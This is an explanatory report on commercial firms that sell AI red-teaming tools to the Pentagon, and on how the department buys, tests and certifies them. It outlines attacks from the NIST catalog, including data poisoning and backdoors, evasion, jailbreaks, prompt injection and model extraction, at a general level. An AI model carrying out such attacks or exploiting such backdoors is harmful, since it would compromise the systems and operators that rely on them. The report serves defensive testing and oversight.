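# Commercial AI security firms selling red-team services to defense customers

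## What AI security vendors sell and how the Pentagon tests AI

Private companies sell AI red-teaming tools and services to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, with the methods an adversary would use, so that the owner can fix its weaknesses before an adversary exploits them. The term comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. The vendors range from small start-ups to some of the largest network security firms.

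Suppose an Army program office has a model that picks out vehicles in drone video. The office knows how accurate the model is on ordinary footage, but not how it performs when an enemy paints a truck in an odd pattern, or whether someone tampered with the model file before delivery. A vendor offers to test for both. The office gives the vendor the file or access to a running copy, and the vendor returns a list of the attacks that worked. The list often includes an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a stated judge (a person or another program) counts as successful.

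The usefulness of that number depends first on coverage, meaning the share of relevant attack types, model types and conditions of use that the test included. A vendor may send a chatbot ten thousand hostile questions without testing how it responds to malicious instructions hidden in a document. The number's usefulness also depends on the vendor's independence. Some vendors supplied training data for the model under test or sell the platform it runs on, and some belong to or take money from the company that developed it. These ties may affect a vendor's impartiality even if its tests are good.

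### Attacks and the products sold against them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes the standard catalog of attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Within each category, it sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access.

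Some attacks happen before anyone uses the model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the model learns something false. A careful attacker can use poisoning to create a backdoor, which is behavior hidden in the model's learned weights that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain marking on a vehicle. A cruder attack exploits model file formats that can store program code alongside the weights. The code runs on the user's computer as soon as someone loads the file, even though the model itself may work perfectly.

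Other attacks target a finished model. In evasion, as NIST calls it, an attacker alters inputs so that the model misreads them. Vassilev and colleagues cite doctored images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the opposite lane, and altered stop signs that a model mistook for speed limit signs. Language models are also open to jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its guardrails should have stopped. A guardrail is any filter or training measure against harmful outputs or hostile inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the system's owner. The attacker can type that text in directly or, as Cisco explains in a summary of the NIST catalog, deliver it through a third-party source, such as an email or web page that the model reads. In model theft, or extraction, the attacker queries a model many times and uses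 the answers to build a copy. An enemy with a good copy of a targeting model can practice evasion against it.

The range of one company shows how the products line up with these attacks. In April 2025 Protect AI, a Seattle firm, and the defense contractor Leidos announced that they would offer three tools to US agencies:

- Guardian does model scanning. It inspects a stored model file for malicious code or tampering, in under a minute according to the company.
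- Recon does attack simulation. It sends many generated attacks to a generative model, scores the responses and recommends guardrails. Its library of attacks gets new entries every week.
- Layer is a runtime filter. It watches a language model in live use for signs of attack.

Model scanning addresses malicious files, and attack simulation addresses jailbreaks and prompt injection. Runtime filtering addresses the same two attacks after deployment, and it is also the natural place to detect the long series of queries needed to steal a model. In human red-teaming, the fourth product, skilled people probe a system by hand. They can invent attacks that are not in any library, but their work is expensive to repeat each time a developer updates the model.

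Poisoning does not fit this scheme well, because a simulated attack finds a backdoor only if it happens to hit the trigger, and weights that contain a backdoor look like any other tables of numbers. Protect AI's products do not cover evasion of cameras and radar. Recon and Layer are for generative and language models, and Guardian inspects files, so the Army office in the example could buy all three and still not know how a coat of paint would affect its model's output.

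### Who sells them

The first group of sellers are specialists, companies whose main business is AI security or testing. They include HiddenLayer, which holds several defense contracts, and Dynamo AI (2025), which announced an Army contract in December 2025 under a federal program for small businesses. Dynamo AI is to write evaluations for Army models, build guardrails suited to Army uses, and run automated stress tests for data leaks, jailbreaks and invented answers. It will therefore be testing systems that contain its own guardrails. This arrangement is common in computer security, where the firm that finds a vulnerability often sells the fix. It gives a vendor a reason to report more flaws in other companies' work than in its own.

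Data contractors form a second group. Scale AI, the main example, grew by preparing training data for AI developers, and in February 2024 it began a pilot project to help the Pentagon evaluate language models. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, describes the Pentagon's evaluations of this period as vendor-led and ad hoc. It recommends that the department's own staff do the red-teaming, arguing that outside vendors are unlikely to reproduce classified threat models or detailed knowledge of a mission. This problem would remain even if the vendors were fully independent.

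The third group consists of large security and AI companies that have bought specialists. Four such purchases came within about a year, here by date of announcement:

- August 2024: Cisco, Robust Intelligence
- April 2025: Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI
- September 2025: F5, CalypsoAI
- September 2025: Check Point, Lakera

All four buyers sell network or application security and can add AI testing to their existing contracts. OpenAI, which later bought the testing firm Promptfoo, differs because it develops models that such a firm might test.

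Vendors have also helped produce the NIST catalog of attacks. SecurityWeek reported that NIST produced an earlier edition with Robust Intelligence. Two of the 2025 edition's six authors work for Cisco, and NIST explains on the page for the Vassilev and colleagues report that a corrected version reflects recent corporate acquisitions. A buyer who measures a vendor's coverage against the catalog is therefore using a standard that a vendor helped produce. However, the contents give little cause for suspicion, because the catalog covers poisoning and evasion at length, and commercial products have the least to offer against those attacks.

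### The Pentagon's own tests

In principle, a vendor's test adds to a series of government tests. Developmental testing comes first, while engineers are still building the system and can change it cheaply. It checks whether the system meets its specifications. For the largest programs, the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the test strategy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises program offices on this stage. On its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the responsible Department of Defense office describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

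Next, in operational testing, a test agency checks whether the system works under realistic conditions when its intended users operate it. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing for major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested arms, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

The rules for AI at this stage are in the Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024. Its most useful safeguard of independence is a separate test set that testers must not share with the developers and that has no example in common with the data used to train and tune the model. A model that has merely memorized its training examples will do poorly on such a set. Live-fire testing shows whether a weapon survives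 an enemy's attack. The manual extends it to AI and requires the trials to include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means querying a system to draw information out of it.

As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, though its drafters promised an update once test procedures for these had matured. The Pentagon's most detailed rules on attacking AI therefore don't cover chatbots and AI agents, the systems for which vendors offer the most products. Perception models, which interpret camera, infrared or radar data, are subject to demanding rules, but few off-the-shelf products are available for them.

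Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney is more critical of the manual. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) argues that it does not require red-teaming as a formal phase of AI model testing, so the department could field systems that perform well but break under deliberate attack. This is correct for tests of the model by itself, where performance under attack is only among the things that testers "may include", but it goes too far as a description of the whole manual, given the live-fire requirement.

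A system also needs an authorization to operate, an official's formal acceptance of the risk, before it can run on a government network. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, and notes that an Army approval for office networks does not carry over to equipment in the field. Congress has also asked for security rules specific to AI. Section 1512 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, signed on December 18, 2025, gave the department 180 days to write a policy covering malicious model files, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. The list, as Courtney gives it, is much like the threats in vendors' marketing and does not include altered sensor images.

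The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, is involved in this work but does not run most of the tests. Under the 2024 manual, it issues guidance on testing AI and helps the test offices develop common tools. Its responsible-AI division also supports a red-teaming program for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, according to budget text in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. However, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

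In early 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any developer's model and runs the government's own tests on it, including adversarial ones. Jamison (2026), in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, reports that the project, called Mystic Depot, also seeks methods for writing tests that are hard to game, at every classification level up to top secret. If the government sets the criteria, a contractor that builds the harness has less room to favor one model than one that designs, runs and grades the tests itself.

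### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to no more than 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and one senior executive, according to a memorandum quoted by DefenseScoop. Counts of the staff before the cuts differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists posts by area in an appendix to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites the same audit for a starting figure of 126. A defense official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians worked there before the order.

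The office's oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they had each taken on more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops.

Hegseth's order ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the cut most relevant to outside testers. The institute, a nonprofit research center, had supplied analysts and managed the department's raw test data, and staff then had no access to the data for about two months. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, had warned of such a loss in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, calling these experts "people you can't just grab off the street". The magazine reported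 that the spread of AI would only increase the need for them. Program offices that still want expert help with AI may well turn to commercial vendors, but GAO's audit examined the office's capacity for oversight and did not measure any such shift.

Outsiders can also see less of the results. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website in the summer of 2026. The annual reports had given Congress and the press an official account of a weapon's faults to compare with the contractor's.

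In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for major weapons. The instruction to try poisoning, evasion and extraction is in a department manual, so on a plain reading the board could waive it.

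The strategy also changes the position of CDAO, which now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), CDAO's staff have turned to carrying out the strategy. Hegseth told CDAO, which also writes guidance on testing AI, to get the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release and to report each month on how fast its main projects deploy AI. He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

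Attack simulation fits easily within a 30-day deadline because the software can run again on each new model with little preparation. A long campaign by human red-teamers may not fit, and an authorization that takes three to six months does not.

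## How the Pentagon buys red-teaming: HiddenLayer's contracts

HiddenLayer's record shows several ways a program office can buy AI security tools. The company, founded in Austin, Texas, in March 2022, specializes in AI security and sells model scanning, attack simulation and runtime monitoring. Between October 2023 and June 2026, it announced two Air Force research contracts, a place on a missile defense contract and a listing in a Pentagon marketplace. Only the research contracts had a stated payment, totaling $3.05 million.

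In contract announcements, a ceiling is the most that agencies may spend under a contract, and an obligation is money that an agency has legally committed to pay. A contract can have a very large ceiling and no obligations.

### Research money for small companies

HiddenLayer's research contracts came from two programs that Congress created to fund research at small companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), federal agencies with outside research budgets of $100 million or more must set aside 3.2 percent of those budgets for the older program, Small Business Innovation Research. Companies compete by submitting proposals. An agency pays for a short feasibility study in Phase I and a prototype in Phase II. Phase III is any later purchase that grows out of the research, paid for from other budgets.

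The Air Force makes many of these awards through AFWERX, its innovation arm. In a January 2023 solicitation, the Department of the Air Force limited Phase I to $75,000 and three months. A company that can already show its idea is feasible may skip Phase I and apply for a "Direct-to-Phase II" contract. On October 24, 2023, HiddenLayer (2023) announced one worth $1.25 million, its second award under the program. Daigle (2023), in *AI contract with U.S. Air Force will secure smart systems*, reported that HiddenLayer would install its detection software, model scanner and security audit reports to protect Air Force models. The detection software was already the company's flagship product, so much of the research probably involved adapting existing tools to Air Force systems.

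The Air Force will probably also get a written report on how the tools performed. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit 6.2*, the text of a small-business contract with another company, requires a final technical report on the work and its results. If HiddenLayer's contract has the same clause, that report would be much better evidence than a press release. HiddenLayer's later announcements do not cite such a report.

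The second contract, worth $1.8 million, began on February 9, 2024, under the Small Business Technology Transfer program, which funds joint research by a small company and a research institution. HiddenLayer (2024) named the University at Buffalo as its partner in work on detecting and responding to attacks on models. *UB faculty part of partnership to accelerate AI security* (Manne, 2024) lists four Buffalo researchers on the project, led by the computer scientist Siwei Lyu. One of them, Sanjukta Smith, described attacks that make image classifiers and fraud detectors misclassify. Few off-the-shelf products address these attacks, known as evasion, so the project may have widened HiddenLayer's coverage. It also brought in researchers from outside the company, although their main contact at HiddenLayer was its chief revenue officer.

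Neither contract is unusual. By HiddenLayer's 2024 announcement, AFWERX had signed 4,697 contracts since 2019, worth more than $2.6 billion, or about $550,000 each.

These awards are valuable mainly for what they can lead to. An agency may give the same company a Phase III contract without a new competition, because the law treats the earlier competition as sufficient, and the company keeps broad rights in the technical data it has produced. Congress also created a larger award in April 2026, when it renewed both programs after a six-month lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company with at least one Phase II award can now seek up to $30 million to turn a prototype into a working system. The company must match that money dollar for dollar with new private capital or other federal funds. For a Pentagon award, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including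 the technology in the department's long-term budget plan. HiddenLayer has the necessary Phase II award, but neither of its later announcements mentions a Phase III contract or one of these larger awards.

The 2024 announcement also names some of HiddenLayer's investors, including the venture arms of Microsoft, IBM and Booz Allen. Microsoft and IBM develop AI models, and Booz Allen builds AI systems for the military, so HiddenLayer could test an investor's product. A venture stake is a weaker tie than full ownership, but a buyer has good reason to ask about it.

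### A place on SHIELD

On December 23, 2025, HiddenLayer (2025) announced its selection for SHIELD, a "$151B" contract that the Missile Defense Agency set up to buy work for Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. Under this indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, selection places HiddenLayer in a pool of companies that can bid against each other for task orders, each with its own scope and price. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the agency wanted a "deep bench" of firms to call on.

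SHIELD's $151 billion ceiling covers all orders to all companies over ten years, according to Forecast International's *Pentagon Mobilizes Industrial Base for “Golden Dome” Missile Shield* (2026). The Missile Defense Agency's *Notice of Awards* (2026) lists 1,014 awards on December 2, 1,086 on December 18 and 340 on January 15, for a total of 2,440. An equal split would be about $62 million per award over the decade, but no company is entitled to any share. MeriTalk reported that the agency obligated no funds on the base award and would add money only with task orders. HiddenLayer could win a large order or earn nothing from SHIELD, and the ceiling doesn't indicate which is more likely.

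HiddenLayer attributed its selection to its "successful past performance" on federal contracts, and Army Technology repeated this explanation as fact. A good record may have helped, but it can't have set HiddenLayer apart from many rivals. The agency received 2,463 proposals, according to Washington Technology's *MDA awards 1,014 companies slots on $151B Golden Dome contract vehicle* (2025). If each award corresponds to one proposal, about 99 percent succeeded. Bloomberg Government reported the results under the headline *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026).

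The selection is also not a sign that the agency plans to buy AI security. Erwin (2025), in *Missile Defense Agency clarifies ‘SHIELD’ vendor selection*, reported the agency's warning that the list of companies was not an early indicator of Golden Dome's requirements. The agency held back all task orders until it had settled the pool, and in January 2026 it was still preparing to take orders. HiddenLayer's announcement advertised a version of its product for networks with no outside connection but did not name a task order. No order to the company had become public by early December 2026, though a classified one might not appear in open records.

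### What "Awardable" means

In the fourth announcement, on June 2, 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) reported "Awardable" status on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a website that CDAO runs to speed up purchases of AI and data products. Federal law normally requires an agency to hold a competition before it buys. Tradewinds holds a general competition in advance, so any defense office can later sign a contract with a listed company without holding another.

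Entrants in this competition submit a video of at most five minutes. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) sets out the rules in force until the end of April 2026, which probably governed HiddenLayer's pitch. Any US company, university or individual may enter, and foreign entrants may too, subject to export law. At least three assessors, drawn from government, industry and academia, rate the video, and a government official makes the final decision. The rating gives 15 percent to the definition of the problem, 40 percent to the technical case for the product, 35 percent to its advance over what the department already has, and 10 percent to the business model.

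The assessment does not require anyone to install or run the product. A company with a mature product must demonstrate it in the video, but the company chooses what to show. The assessors do not measure the product against a particular military need or consider the company's security authorizations in the rating. A company that fails gets comments and the offer of a coaching session, and can try again in any later month. Holders of small-business research awards, such as HiddenLayer, can enter a separate section of the site without a new assessment. For that section, staff check such things as whether the video is audible and the charts are legible.

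Even so, Tradewinds, the main marketplace, is harder to enter than SHIELD. By September 2026, it had received 4,509 submissions and listed 1,559 solutions as awardable, about 35 percent. Sales are much rarer than listings, and in 2025 the marketplace led to only 80 awards, worth $1.753 billion. Large suppliers won many of the known contracts. Tradewinds' *Awarded Solutions* had 42 entries in May 2026, before HiddenLayer's listing. Seven belonged to the data company Palantir, five to Scale AI, and two to MORSE, a company that tests AI. The list leaves out classified awards.

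Under CDAO's rules, a listing "does not guarantee any current or future award". But Tradewinds' *Awardable Vendor Media Kit* gives companies a badge, which it calls "a symbol of excellence and trust", and a fill-in-the-blank press release. HiddenLayer's announcement follows this template closely, including the sentence about a "competitive field of applicants" whose solutions showed "innovation, scalability, and potential impact". A biomedical research group at George Washington University used the same template in July 2025 (HIVE Lab, *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Awardable Status*, 2025). The praise is therefore not specific to HiddenLayer's product. Only government users can watch the videos, so outsiders cannot check the pitch either.

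The media kit forbids calling the status a "sole source authorization", meaning permission to buy from one company without competition. Scale AI nevertheless describes listed products as awardable in a style "similar to a Sole Source". That is legally wrong but fairly describes the buyer's experience. Tradewinds' *Acquisition Guide* (2025) says contracting officers need neither further competition nor a sole-source justification. They choose a video, agree on scope and price with the company, often by email, and sign. Asking for a demonstration first is optional.

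### The testing agreement that nobody used

The Pentagon had already tried a purchasing route specifically for AI testing. In early 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), CDAO's predecessor, set up blanket purchase agreements with 79 vendors. These agreements set general terms in advance but bind neither side until an agency places an order. Each had a ceiling of up to $15 million. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services* later promised "vetted vendors" for independent testing, with orders completed in less than 90 days.

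JAIC's $249 million ceiling caused the same confusion as SHIELD's because it covered the whole arrangement rather than a single team. GovCon Wire (2022) reported that JAIC had awarded Scale AI a $249 million agreement, and Noblis' *JAIC Factsheet* (2023) gives the same ceiling for a different team, which included the red-teaming specialist CalypsoAI.

The arrangement seems to have produced no business. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, a page in a database of federal contracts, shows no money obligated about two-thirds of the way through the ordering period, which ends in January 2027. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the entry for Scale AI's own agreement, also shows no orders. HigherGov may have missed orders, but it records $12.7 million for a single vendor under JAIC's parallel agreement for preparing AI data. Defense offices evidently knew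 how to use JAIC's contracts and were more willing to pay for data preparation than for testing.

CDAO has kept the testing agreement open but decided not to admit new vendors in fiscal year 2025. Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* directs interested companies to the video marketplace instead. CDAO thus steers new testing firms to a general catalog, where testing is one of many categories, rather than to a list of vetted testers.

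### Other routes to a sale

An other transaction agreement is a binding defense agreement that is not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. The name comes from the statute, which allows transactions "other than" contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. The two sides can negotiate most terms freely, including payment and intellectual property, and the company has fewer compliance duties. This suits commercial companies that have never kept their accounts to defense standards. According to the Tradewinds guide, these agreements are not always quicker, because a specially authorized official must sign them.

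The law allows such agreements for research and for prototypes. In a research agreement, the government may not contribute more than the other parties combined. Prototype agreements matter more to testing vendors because, if an agency chose the company competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully, the agency may buy the product in quantity without a new competition. Prototype agreements above $100 million need personal approval from a military department's senior procurement executive, and those above $500 million need an under secretary's. A buyer could make the prototype stage a real trial if the agreement required the tool to find a set share of flaws planted by government testers.

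A specialist can also sell through a prime contractor, a large company that holds the main contract and brings in others. Protect AI took this route with Leidos, which has 48,000 employees and annual revenue of about $16.7 billion. Protect AI described a "collaboration" to build its tools into Leidos's projects for agencies, but the announcement named no customer, contract or sum. Resale spares a small company from having to win its own contracts and gives it access to customers it could not easily reach. However, Leidos may use Protect AI's tools to check systems that Leidos itself has built, in which case Protect AI would be working for the company whose systems are being tested.

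Dynamo AI's Army contract is a Direct-to-Phase II research award, like HiddenLayer's of 2023, rather than a direct purchase of testing services. The company did not disclose the award's value. The Army did contract directly with MORSECORP of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for "advanced test and evaluation" of AI algorithms. Defense Daily reported a fixed price of $44.9 million, with $3.2 million of fiscal 2022 money obligated at the time of award. The full price was again many times the first commitment, but the contract named one company, a definite task and a completion date in August 2025.

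| Route | Speed | Size | Competition | Must the buyer test the product first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business research contract | Can skip a first phase of up to three months | $1.25 million and $1.8 million for HiddenLayer | Among small companies; none for Phase III | No |
| Place on SHIELD | No orders until the pool was complete | No money on entry; $151 billion ceiling for all orders | Nearly all bidders admitted, then bidding for each order | Not for entry; an order can require it |
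| Tradewinds listing | Median of 45 days to a contract in 2025 | No money on listing; awards averaged about $22 million in 2025 | Panel rates a video; no further contest | No; demonstrations are optional |
| Prototype other transaction agreement | Varies | Extra approval above $100 million | Needed at the prototype stage for follow-on production | Not at the start; the prototype must succeed before follow-on production |
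| Resale through a prime contractor | Quick if the prime already has a suitable contract | No sum announced for Protect AI | Mainly for the prime's own contract | Usually not; the buyer relies on the prime |
| Direct contract | Often slower than the other routes | $44.9 million for MORSECORP | Open bidding in MORSECORP's case | Depends on the terms of the bidding |

### Fast buying and thin evidence

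The Pentagon has good reason to buy quickly, because attacks on AI change faster than it usually buys. A fixed list of approved testers also goes out of date. The government signed the testing agreements in January 2022, two months before HiddenLayer existed. Tradewinds, by contrast, counted 221 companies new to the department in 2025. Small early contracts also limit losses. If HiddenLayer's tools had failed on Air Force models, the Air Force would have lost $1.25 million, but it would have learned something useful from the failure.

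One objection is that each award becomes a credential for the next, although nobody outside government has seen a result. HiddenLayer cited its earlier federal work to explain its place on SHIELD, and a trade outlet repeated the explanation. None of the company's four announcements includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or any other measure of how well the product works. Both research announcements carry a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily those of the Air Force. HiddenLayer has raised $100 million in a single funding round, according to its newsroom, so the Air Force contracts are probably worth more to it as references than as income.

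This objection is strongest against outsiders' use of the announcements, because a government buyer can also ask the Air Force for its final reports and the vendor for a demonstration. But a buyer in a hurry can skip both, and a vendor's demonstration will feature attacks that its product catches. The office could better check each candidate by giving it a few dozen model files, some of them tampered with, and counting how many of those the scanner finds and how many clean files it flags. Scanning takes minutes, so once someone has prepared the files, the trial would fit easily within Tradewinds' 45-day median.

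## Getting a commercial testing tool onto a classified network

The offline platform that HiddenLayer advertised in its SHIELD announcement is meant for airgapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. The military keeps unclassified work on NIPRNet, secret work on SIPRNet and top-secret intelligence on JWICS. A model that processes intelligence reports runs on SIPRNet or JWICS, and a testing tool has to run on the same network to test the model as its users run it.

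According to HiddenLayer's *Airgap Release Notes*, the first offline release of its platform, version 2025.11.03, has only a scanner for model files, a monitor for models in use, and a console for viewing results. It does not include attack simulation, a separate product that HiddenLayer launched in November 2024 (*Security for AI Platform Expansion*, 2024). HiddenLayer's SHIELD announcement lists "testing" among the offline platform's functions. That may simply mean scanning, or a later offline release may have added attack simulation. A program office should ask HiddenLayer whether the offline platform includes it.

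### Approval for cloud services

Most vendors host their tools in the cloud. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration, checks the security of cloud services for unclassified federal use. An outside assessor examines the service once, and many agencies can reuse the result. An agency's own authorization covers only that agency, according to guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

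FedRAMP published new rules on June 25, 2026, which become mandatory for everyone in January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP now grants a "certification" instead of an "authorization". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the new word avoids confusion with an authorization to operate. Four classes, A to D, replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels. Class B corresponds roughly to Low and Class C to Moderate. A newcomer can enter Class A with a common commercial audit report, but FedRAMP (2026) gives it 12 months after its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class.

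The new certification route, 20x, relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP opened it for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026, and announced the first full Class C certification nine weeks later, on November 2. Those nine weeks don't include the time the company spent preparing. A pilot for Class D, the highest class, was due in late 2026.

The Defense Department adds its own scale of impact levels, which DoD (2025) defines in a cloud security guide:

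- Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs little protection, such as public websites.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.
- Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified information up to secret.

The Defense Information Systems Agency provisionally authorizes each cloud service at a given impact level. The Defense Department accepts FedRAMP Moderate at level 2, according to the DoD Cyber Exchange. Level 6 is much harder to reach. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a FedRAMP High baseline with extra military controls, on dedicated infrastructure in buildings approved for classified work. Few start-ups could afford to build that for one product.

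HiddenLayer avoids this expense because its offline version is not a cloud service. The customer installs the software on its own machines or in a classified cloud that already has approval. FedRAMP certification would help HiddenLayer sell its ordinary cloud version to civilian agencies and to the military for unclassified work, but it would not get the offline version approved for SIPRNet.

### Which vendors have certifications

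The FedRAMP marketplace had 648 listings in May 2026. None was under the names of the testing specialists HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Lakera, Dynamo AI, Mindgard or Zenity. Scale AI's data platform was authorized, as were chatbot services from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, so some of the models likely to need testing were listed before the specialists that test them.

Government policy partly explains this order. In August 2025, GSA prioritized conversational AI "designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers" (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service needs demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and it must be able to meet FedRAMP's 20x requirements within two months. Testing tools have few users in any agency and do not fit the description.

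The large companies that bought specialists are better placed. Palo Alto Networks' main government cloud had 27 authorizations on the May list, Cisco's security cloud had three, Check Point's platform had one, and F5's had none yet. The list does not show whether these entries cover the AI testing tools the companies acquired, so a buyer has to ask. An existing platform can help. The security firm Qualys (2026) announced Class C status for its AI testing product in May, and the official list has Qualys's platforms but no separate entry for that product.

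Vendors' announcements can also suggest more progress than the vendors have made. Zenity, which secures AI agents, announced FedRAMP "In Process" status in March 2026 (TechIntelPro, *Zenity Achieves FedRAMP "In Process" for AI Agent Security*, 2026). Two months later it was still not on FedRAMP's list, though a product can run inside a partner's certified platform. Casco, a start-up that sells automated attacks on software, was listed in August. Brandel (2026) called this a first step toward Class C in *Casco is the first standalone FedRAMP-listed agentic offensive security platform*. Since July 2026, companies at the beginning of the process have been able to appear in the marketplace, so a listing alone is weak evidence of security.

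### Authorization, clearances and the transfer of files

Whichever version an office buys, it needs an authorization to operate. In *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) found no official data on how long this takes. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded waits of up to 36 months. The sample is small and the firm works on such assessments, but 36 months is far above Courtney's usual range of three to six months. Both figures could be right, because program managers start counting when a contract is awarded, while approving officials start when they receive a complete application.

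The office must first find an official with authority over its type of system. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, and no central directory exists. The office then classifies the system by sensitivity and selects security controls, usually several hundred, from a federal catalog of over 1,000. After the contractor implements and documents the controls, an assessor reviews the evidence and the application joins the official's queue. An approval lasts up to three years and covers one system used for one mission, so if an Air Force unit gets HiddenLayer's scanner approved, an Army unit may have to repeat the process. A system that handles compartmented intelligence also needs a second approval from the intelligence agencies.

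HiddenLayer ships its scanner and monitor as containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. This may make them easier to get onto a classified network, because the military has approved several platforms for hosting containers, including Second Front's Game Warden. Carroll estimates that such platforms can satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls for software designed to run on them, but also reports that some assessors struggle to understand containers.

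A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants it after examining the company's ownership, and senior managers need personal clearances too. A government customer or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires access, which is difficult for a start-up that needs the clearance to win the work.

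Software that the customer runs itself reduces the need for cleared vendor staff. HiddenLayer promises that data stays with the customer unless the customer shares it, so the government's own cleared staff could install the platform and read the results. But if the scanner flags a secret model and nobody on site understands why, an uncleared HiddenLayer engineer in Austin cannot look at the file. Human red-teaming on the network always needs cleared people.

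Staff must then move the software onto the classified network. HiddenLayer supplies its console as a single archive file for a Linux machine, and the customer must set up the supporting services. Staff typically check such a file for malware, then carry it over on approved media or send it through a guarded transfer system. Every update takes the same route, even a small fix. The first release, for example, had a bug that put wrong times on records of model activity in the console. HiddenLayer said the bug did not affect functionality, but an investigator reconstructing an attack would want correct times. A large update may also need a new review by the authorizing official.

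### What stops working offline

Model scanning and runtime monitoring work well on a disconnected network because both can run entirely on local machines. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Getting Started* says these two tools have the same functionality as in the cloud version. For the platform as a whole, however, it says that features will arrive later and that some need the internet, and it recommends the cloud version wherever possible.

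Attack simulation tends to depend on outside services. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) describes a simulator that draws on a proprietary attack library and that customers manage from the company's cloud. According to the company's *AI Red Teaming*, a client program on the customer's private network connects the service to models there. No secret network would allow such a connection. Many simulators also use an outside language model to write new attacks or judge the tested model's answers.

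| Function | On a disconnected network | What the customer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning model files | Works | New detection rules, by hand |
| Runtime monitoring | Works | New detection rules, by hand |
| Replaying stored attacks | Works, but the library ages | New library files |
| Writing new attacks with a language model | Fails if the model is remote | A local model and hardware to run it |
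| Judging answers with a language model | Fails if the model is remote | A local judge, checked against human ratings |
| Reports and dashboards | Fail if the vendor hosts them | A local console |

Local models can substitute for those in the vendor's cloud. Elastic, a software company, uses Google's Gemini models on disconnected hardware to investigate security incidents, and an attack simulator could use them similarly. But a different judge model may count different answers as successes, so attack success rates from the classified network and the vendor's cloud are not comparable until someone has run both judges on the same answers. If the network has only one large language model, the model under test would be grading itself. A commercial model may also refuse to write attacks because of its guardrails.

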